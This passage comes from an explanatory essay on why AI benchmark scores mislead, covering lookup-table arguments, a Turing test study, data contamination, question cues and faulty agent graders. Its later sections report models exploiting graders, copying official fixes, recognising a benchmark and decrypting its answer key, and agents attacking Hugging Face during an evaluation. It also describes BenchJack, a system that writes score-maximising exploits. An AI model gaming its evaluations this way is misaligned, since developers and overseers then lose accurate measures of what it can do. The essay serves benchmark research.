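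Hans and Jones both got their answers from people who were present. A program running by itself cannot do that, but it can exploit regularities in the questions. If the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, "choose the longest" is a very compact program that scores well. Compression guarantees only that the machine has found some regularity linking questions to acceptable answers. In an unrestricted conversation, it is hard to think of a regularity that would work for cookery, grief and long division without amounting to a good deal of knowledge. It is easy to think of one for a narrow test, so the argument from compression gives much weaker support there.

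Philosophers disagree about whether something compact could converse perfectly well on every subject without thinking. Block suggested a computer that predicts what a particular person would type by calculating the motion of every particle in their body. The storage it needs would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and he thought it was arguably unintelligent. According to Shieber, Block later said that a closely related claim, about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, went too far.

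### A table with a thousand entries

A complete table for a public benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions needs 1,000 entries. If the questions come in a fixed order with four options each, the answers take up 2,000 bits. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold that answer key about three billion times over. By Shieber's method, a complete table of conversations that filled the same space would cover only eight or nine words of questions. This is a good reason to doubt that the model converses by looking up whole conversations, but it has ample room to memorise a benchmark. Whether models do memorise benchmarks depends on contamination, which the next section covers.

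Shieber also explains why it matters who chooses the questions. He compares the Turing test to an *interactive proof*, a procedure from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable challenges. The proof convinces only the person who made up the challenges and kept them secret. If a salesman asks a program only about subjects he knows it can handle, the transcript will look just like that of a genuine test, but an onlooker will learn nothing from it about how the program copes with anything else. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Developers can read all the questions in a public benchmark beforehand, so outsiders who see a high score are in much the same position as the onlooker.

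If a test draws fresh questions from a large enough set, a program cannot rely on a table of every answer. For example, there are 10^40 ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to twenty digits, and no computer could store all their sums. A program that gets randomly chosen sums from this set right must be using some procedure. This nearly proves that it can add, because people define the capacity for addition by its results. A similar test would not come as close to proving a capacity for reasoning or moral judgement, because the program might be using a compact procedure that produces the right answers without that capacity.

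### Could the table think?

According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears about Block's machine agrees that it is not intelligent. He thinks they agree too quickly, because they picture the simple lookup program and forget the table.

McDermott asks where the table came from. Suppose that actors wrote it by imagining every conversation Aunt Bertha might have. If one actor were answering the interrogator live, the machine would obviously be cheating. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors stayed one step ahead by each preparing a reply to a different next remark. The same is true if they work two or three steps ahead, and McDermott sees no point at which preparing further ahead would make this a fair test of the machine. A table that the actors completed before the conversation began is the last case in this series, so he rules it out as a contestant.

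McDermott then describes another way the table could be made. If cognitive science succeeds, someone may one day write a program that works the way Aunt Bertha's mind does. Such a program can pass through only a finite number of states in an hour, so a second program could in principle go through every possible input, record what the first would do, and produce the whole table without anybody thinking up the replies. McDermott regards the result as an optimised version of the original program. He argues that if we would credit the original with beliefs, we should credit the table with them too, so we can't dismiss its intelligence out of hand.

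This weakens the third premise but doesn't establish the opposite. Programmers optimise software to give the same outputs faster, and whether this would preserve thinking is the point in dispute. The original program could also carry on into a second hour, which the table can't do. McDermott describes this as a shorter lifespan, but it looks more like the difference between knowing how to add and having a list of sums below 100. Block would say that the table's origin is irrelevant. He holds that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because looking things up is such elementary processing. The disagreement is over whether the thinking has to happen while the machine is replying or can all happen beforehand.

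### The Chinese room

Block's argument concerns one unusual way of passing, whereas Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that no program, however it works, would be enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room with a program for conversing in Chinese, written out as instructions in English. People pass Chinese characters under the door, and he follows the instructions with pencil and paper to produce excellent replies in Chinese. He knows no Chinese and learns none by doing this. A computer running the program does only what he does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

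If Searle is right, compression makes no difference, because he could be following a compact program instead of a table. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he claims that a brain's physical powers produce understanding and that manipulating symbols by rule does not.

The most common reply is that Searle is one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the instructions and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work in his head, and would still not understand a word. Others say that the symbols would have meaning if the program controlled a robot that could see and handle the things they stand for. Searle replies that the robot's camera would just send him more symbols. Some critics Aaronson discusses think that the story misleads us about scale, by encouraging us to picture something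 as simple as a lookup table. They say that the real program would have to be enormously more complicated, so we should not trust our intuitions about a man with a rule book.

Shieber explains the underlying disagreement with two comparisons. People on Searle's side think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can show all the symptoms and still be faking. Turing's defenders think it is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. The two sides disagree about whether to define intelligence by its results or by how those results come about.

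Searle's argument is unhelpful for choosing between benchmarks. On his account, neither kind of program understands, whether it has memorised the answers or works them out, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a test that distinguishes the two.

### Human judges in 2025

Block removed the human interrogator from his version of the test partly because of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA searches each message for key words and responds to the one Weizenbaum ranked highest. If a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", it picks "father" over "everybody" and asks what else comes to mind about the user's father. It can also change "you" to "I" to turn a complaint into a question, and when it finds no key word it may go back to something the user said earlier. The program is about two hundred lines long, according to Block, yet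 Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) compared ELIZA with three language models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, half of which had eight messages or fewer.

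They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who leaves out full stops, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, all games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
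| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Both models with the persona passed by Turing's standard. The interrogators could still tell some machines from people. They picked out the real person in about three quarters of the games against ELIZA, while guessing would have been right about half the time.

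A perfect imitation of a person would be judged the human in half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona was judged the human in 73%, so the interrogators were reacting to a real difference between it and the people, but they misread it. Reversing their verdicts would have made them right nearly three times out of four. Something about the persona must have fitted their idea of a human better than the actual humans did.

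The interrogators' questions give some idea of what they were judging. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typo. They judged most accurately when they said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Harder questions can expose a weak program. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, Aaronson asked a chatbot that had supposedly passed the Turing test how many legs an ant has, and it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

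Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, not intelligence directly. They argue that the models didn't win by superficial tricks alone, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. That does make the test harder to pass than one that judges a machine by itself. But the researchers had picked the persona after trying five prompts on seven models to see which did best, and the human players had no such help in learning what interrogators expect.

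GPT-4.5's score roughly doubled with the persona, which instructed it to display less knowledge. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though GPT-4.5 could write essays and solve problems and ELIZA could only rearrange a user's sentences. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

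## Remembered answers and cues in the questions

Kevin, the vase inspector, could pass his test without being able to spot forgeries, either by remembering the labels or by picking out the battered vases. A language model can likewise pass a benchmark through recall or a shortcut. Recall means giving an answer the model has already seen for that particular item. A shortcut is a rule, such as "choose the longest option", that gives right answers by using a cue unrelated to the capacity being measured.

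Recall doesn't help with a new item, even one written by the same people in the same style. A shortcut still works on new items as long as the cue goes with the right answer. A new vase from the same collection would therefore expose Kevin if he had memorised labels. If he looks for wear and tear instead, the auctioneer would need a battered genuine vase or a forgery in perfect condition to expose him.

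### What recall does to a score

Suppose a model recalls 40% of the items in a benchmark and gets 95% of those right. It has to solve the other 60%, and gets half of them right. Its score is then

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68.

The model scores 68%, but it would score about 50% on new items of the same difficulty. More than half of its right answers come from recall. This cannot be inferred from the score alone, because a model that recalls nothing and solves 68% of the items would get the same score, as would one that recalls 20% of the items and solves 60% of the rest.

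A second test with fresh items can tell these models apart. If the model scores 68% on the original test and 50% on the fresh items, and we assume it gets 95% of recalled items right, then it recalled (68 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 40%, of the original items.

The gap between a model's scores on old and new items shrinks as the model gets better at solving them. A model that recalls the same 40% but can solve 90% of items scores 92% on the old benchmark and 90% on new items. A small gap is therefore good evidence that the old score is about right, but poor evidence that the model has never seen the old items.

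### How items get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways benchmark material gets into training data. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files. They may also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that discuss the items. Question-and-answer collections used later in training may include benchmark-like material. Some developers add the items on purpose to raise their scores.

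Most developers try to filter test items out of training data, usually by deleting passages that share a long run of words or characters with a test item. This catches few reworded items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. They checked only 1% of the data from the first stage of training, so the true CodeForces figure is probably higher. They then ran several published filters on the matches, and none removed more than 6.5% of them.

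To test whether such passages matter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%, and accuracy on the other half, which was left out of the training, rose by just as much. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed the reworded puzzles into ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for Olmo 3, four per test item in every 10,000 training examples. Three different models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half left out than after the same training without the puzzles.

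The gain on the untouched half cannot come from recalling those items. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization, because it mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks. On MuSR, the evidence for this is thin, because the related benchmark was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored close to chance both before and after training. On MBPP, training on reworded items also raised the score on a separate programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. Still, the MuSR result is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a benchmark by keeping half of it secret, since training on versions of the public half can also raise scores on the secret half.

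### Two studies of school mathematics

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test for recall in which a model receives the first 60% of a problem and has to continue it. If the model often produces the missing text word for word, or gives the right answer when given only part of the question, it has probably seen the problem before.

Writing new items that match the old ones measures the effect on scores more directly. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and kept the problems private.

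The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people four old problems and one new one and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People picked it 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes.

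Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, as one would expect if those models had partly memorised the problems. The best models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers may have filtered the training data better, or that the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They prefer the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller models did, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one model.

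Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small model, did 6 points worse on GSM1k but still solved over half of the problems. It had probably seen some of the old problems, and it could also do some grade-school mathematics.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. A system that works the problems out should do about equally well on every version, but one small model, Gemma2-9B, scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals were in the training data. For a few models, including GPT-4o, the drop from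 the original problems to the new versions was negligible.

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%, which they took as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. The models may have learned to use every number in a problem, a shortcut that nearly always works on school problems but fails when the added clause contains an irrelevant number. Recall is a weaker explanation, because the models had trouble even after seeing several worked examples of the same question.

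All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long surpassed them, so neither study shows how well current models do mathematics.

### Why developers dropped SWE-bench Verified

More recent evidence about recall comes mostly from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems. Each task starts from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if its changes to the code pass tests it cannot see. The reports, the code and the original programmers' fixes are public.

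OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns, to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after receiving little more than the task's identification number.

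OpenAI also found faults in the hidden tests that make recall more useful. In one task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for, so a good engineer could fix the problem and still fail. GPT-5.2 noted during this task that such a parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, which it could have known only from its training data. Passing a task like this is better evidence of memory than of engineering skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

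Anthropic took the milder step of screening SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and excluding suspicious ones from the headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which cites the release notes for Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It has since withdrawn that recommendation too, because it estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

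A model that can recite a fix may still solve the task without reciting it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity contributes to the score by disguising the code. They reworded the bug reports and renamed files, functions and variables, so that `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite` throughout. They also changed the order of definitions and rewrote the code near the bug to do the same thing in a different way. They then checked that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

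| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The models' scores fell by between 6 and 14 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the bug reports caused almost none. The models also had to search much more. On one task, a model needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code to reach the same fix.

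To test whether disguised code is harder to work with, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports their view that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. Losing the same proportion of passes as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving four or five fewer, and random variation could easily hide a drop that small.

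It is also unclear how much of the lost score came from remembering the fixes, because the disguise takes away ordinary experience with a project too. An engineer who has worked for years on Django, one of the 12 projects, knows where things are and what they are called, and would be slower if somebody renamed everything. The models kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their original scores, so most of their passes did not depend on the familiar names.

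Recall seems to vary widely between models and tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build whole programs from a specification and measured the share of 12-token runs in the generated code that also occurred in the original program. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks. Programmers working separately do write some identical lines, but eight other models had no task above half, so shared conventions are unlikely to explain the overlap. *SWE Atlas* made a similar comparison on different programming tasks and found that successful solutions were mostly unlike the originals. Word-for-word copying was therefore not the main route to success there, though memory may still have helped in subtler ways.

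### Cues in the wording

Benchmark questions sometimes contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that researchers who screened successful SWE-bench fixes by hand found that in about a third of them, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. A model can use this without having seen the task before.

Most cues are less obvious. In one well-known early case, programs had to read two sentences and judge whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple program could do far better than chance after reading only the second sentence. People had written the second sentences to order, and when they had to contradict the first sentence, they often used words like "nobody" or "never". The program could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it met one of these words. It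 could not have been judging how the two sentences were related, because it had read only one of them. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence of shortcuts in language.

The same method works for any test that is supposed to need a particular input. Researchers can remove the input and measure how much of the score is left.

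### Image questions without the images

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models that accept both text and images. They first wrote 200 questions that make sense only with a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without one. On average, the models described details of the missing picture in over 60% of cases, without expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro replied that the plate was from Texas and read BYR 3342. Asadi and colleagues call such an imagined picture a mirage.

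They then ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all leading models, on six widely used benchmarks with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks covered general image and video understanding, and three were medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their original accuracy. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

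These percentages are easy to misread because they don't account for guessing. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and guesses at random without them. It would still get about 50% right by guessing, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy, even though it has no useful cue. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. The others mostly offer four or five options, so guessing explains less of their results.

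Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to compare raw scores on three of the benchmarks. The last column relates to their proposed fix, which removes every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects, 4 options) | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 67% |
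| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 50% | 68% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine, 5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 41% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 49% | 39% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy, 5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 45% | 22% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 23% |

Without images, every model beat guessing, most by a wide margin. The MMMU-Pro result is especially striking because the benchmark's makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case the accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added, but these figures show the reverse for Gemini 3 Pro on the last two benchmarks. The figures may come from separate runs.

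The models could have been recalling answers, using cues, or both. When Asadi and colleagues named the benchmark in the instructions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both benchmarks where they tried this, which suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training. Some questions can also be answered by ordinary reasoning from the text. For example, a doctor might name the most likely diagnosis without looking at the scan if the question describes the patient's age, history and symptoms in detail.

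To test how well a model could score using only cues in the questions, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen 2.5. It has 3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, so it is unlikely to have already seen those questions. They trained it on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the X-rays removed, then tested it on held-out questions. It beat every leading model in the comparison, and the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

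This shows that the benchmark can be passed without seeing the images. The model had no way to receive an image, and it had not trained on the test questions, so it must have learned regularities that link the wording of ReXVQA questions to their answers. The radiologists were at a disadvantage, because they had not studied 100,000 answers to learn the habits of the people and programs that wrote the questions. Scoring above them on this benchmark is no evidence that a system can read X-rays, since a system that has never seen one can do it.

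As Asadi and colleagues say, the result does not prove that models ignore the images they receive. A model that can guess many answers without the images may still use them when they are provided. In the table, adding the images raised scores by between 17 and 40 points, which is some evidence that the models do use them. The table does not show which correct answers depended on the image.

### Swapping one X-ray for another

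Removing the image is a crude test of whether a model uses it, because the model may react to the absence itself. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank. Three models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points, while GPT-4o lost 27.9. Much of GPT-4o's drop came from refusing to answer, which is the sensible response to a blank image, so the larger drop is weak evidence that it relied on the images more than the other models did.

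Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used a better test, in which they kept the question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray. Suppose the question is whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, and the original does. In a same-label swap, the new patient also has pneumonia, so the answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new patient doesn't, so a model that reads the X-ray should change its answer to no. A model that answers from the question alone will not change its answer in either case.

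They tested five models that accept images, two that accept only text, and a simple classifier that uses only the X-ray. The table shows how often each system that received images changed a correct answer.

| System | Changed after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 18% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
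| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B sometimes changed its answer, but hardly more often when the correct answer had changed than when it had not. The first four systems' answers tended to follow what the new X-ray showed, so those systems did use the image.

Those four systems still kept around half of their correct answers when the new X-ray no longer supported them. Some of these unchanged answers probably came from misreading the new X-ray rather than ignoring it, since the image-only classifier, which received no question, also kept 40% of its correct answers.

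The same study gives an example of a cue that lies in the benchmark as a whole. In one group of 452 questions, the finding named was always present, so the correct answer was always yes. A text-only model scored 92% on this group because it tended to say yes, and LLaVA-Med-7B was almost always right. On a smaller set of 80 such cases, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, where half the answers were no, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

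A model may also use images in one field but hardly use them in another. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with similar ones that had a different correct answer. The small models they tested then scored at most 6.5 points lower on medical benchmarks but 48 to 61 points lower on general ones.

### Repairs and their limits

To fix the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues delete the questions that models can answer without the image. This takes little work and can be done on existing benchmarks, but it removed about three quarters of the questions from each of the three they cleaned. Some of those deletions were due to lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of them, and the procedure would delete those questions even if their wording contained no cue.

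The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, they fell to between 15% and 23%, about what guessing would give. The procedure keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text, so it favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer and questions with a mistake in the answer key. The low scores could come from this selection or from the models being poor at reading microscope images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. A new model might use a cue that none of those three had found.

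Benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, then drop the questions it gets right. GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without mentioning it, so this check misses some questions that a model can answer without seeing the image.

Another fix is to keep the questions private, which works well against recall as long as they stay private. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k problems to the companies whose models they tested, and could only trust that nobody would train on them. Privacy does little against shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model did well on held-out X-ray questions because those questions came from the same source as the public ones and contained the same cues. Privacy also makes faults harder to find, since outsiders cannot check the questions.

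Altering test items can guard against both remembered answers and cues in the questions, but only if whoever alters them knows what to change. Changing the numbers in a word problem makes a remembered answer wrong, but does nothing about the habit of using every number. Swapping X-rays exposes a model that answers from the question alone, but two patients' X-rays differ in many ways besides the pneumonia. Sicker patients, for example, more often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. A model could answer correctly for both X-rays by using signs like these in the images, without recognising the pneumonia itself.

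Lotfinia and colleagues tried to check for this by blacking out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three models that used images then changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers, and changed fewer when the black rectangle was somewhere else. Two radiologists did the same task on 100 of these X-rays, and covering the marked area changed 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. So the models' unchanged answers may not mean that they relied on something other than the finding. Either there was often enough evidence outside the rectangle, or the radiologists were also going by something else.

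## Scores raised by aiming at the grader

Graders make mistakes, and a system that exploits those mistakes can raise its score without doing the task. Remembering an answer or using a cue in the question, by contrast, works even when the grader is perfect. Exploiting the grader is most common with agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A grader can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a stored letter, but to decide whether an agent has repaired a program or changed an airline booking correctly, it has to inspect what the agent left behind.

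### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in an essay on British monetary policy. It applies to benchmarks because developers use scores to choose between versions of a model, and often train models on tasks with similar graders.

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each version's score is the percentage of tasks it solves plus the percentage it passes without solving, because of faults in the grader. Suppose these two percentages vary independently from version to version, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the winner will score about 18 points above the typical version, but only about 9 of those points will come from solving more tasks.

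If the versions differ twice as much in how well they exploit the grader's faults as in how well they solve the tasks, the winner will score about 28 points above the typical version, and fewer than 6 of those points will come from solving more tasks. A worse grader therefore increases the measured improvement while reducing the real one. Training can have a similar effect, because exploiting a fault may be much easier to learn than the skill being tested.

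### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the capacity the benchmark is meant to measure, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it completed the task. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

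One of the ten, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Some of its airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes such a task if it leaves the booking database unchanged. A program that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. It presumably handled some of the permitted requests, which the idle program can't do, so its lower score doesn't mean it is less capable. But the baseline for these tasks is 38%, just as guessing sets a baseline of 25% on a test with four options.

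Other graders accepted wrong answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the study for general readers, describes a task that asked an agent how long a journey would take. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, the grader varied the numbers it gave each program but not how they were arranged. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

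Faulty graders can also hide a capacity. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a desktop computer, and some of its tasks involve real websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered the best open-source agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight leading agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the group's program solved no tasks but scored at or near 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

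The group then automated the search for faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that guides a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and how it scores results. It then looks for eight kinds of fault that the group had identified in earlier incidents. Finally, it writes a program designed to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must follow the benchmark's official procedure and can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

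Several of the eight kinds of fault come from poor separation between the agent and the grader. They may share a computer, which lets the agent interfere with the marking, or the answers may be somewhere the agent can reach. A grader may run code the agent supplied, or rely on test results the agent could have altered. Some benchmarks give the agent far more access than the task needs. The other faults are in the scoring. A grader may match answers too loosely or check for something easier than the task, and if the grader is a language model, wording in the answer may influence the score.

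Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks. It produced working exploits for all ten, with near-perfect scores on nine. It found 219 distinct faults, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single fault that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the faults. The repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and only four benchmarks became less than half as exploitable as before. Three rounds of repairs reduced exploitability to below 10% in those four, and to zero in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in these two, but some may still exist. Wang and colleagues think that some of the other benchmarks need to be redesigned because the agent and the grader run inside the same process.

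### What a gamed score shows

The audits show that a system without the intended skills could get top marks on these benchmarks, but not that any model on the public rankings did so. BenchJack studied each benchmark's code in advance to break it, whereas a model taking the test normally starts from the task.

Models sometimes exploit graders without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluator's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from 2025, did this in more than 30% of runs. They also describe IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, the set of software repair tasks. The model got about a quarter of its passes by copying the official fixes from the project's history. Without those passes, its score falls to about 61%.

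Even 61% might underestimate what the model could do, since it may have copied some fixes that it could have written itself. To find out, someone would have to remove the history and rerun the tasks. Reading the agent's action log can at least identify the suspicious passes, although Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found automatic detectors unreliable.

Getting round a test can also take considerable skill. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Those passes are good evidence that the model can identify a test from its questions and break the protection on the answer key, though they are poor evidence of skill at web research. A Berkeley exploit can run without any skill once somebody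 has written it, and the cleverness is its maker's, as with Block's table of conversations.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers, and that many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

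### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed.

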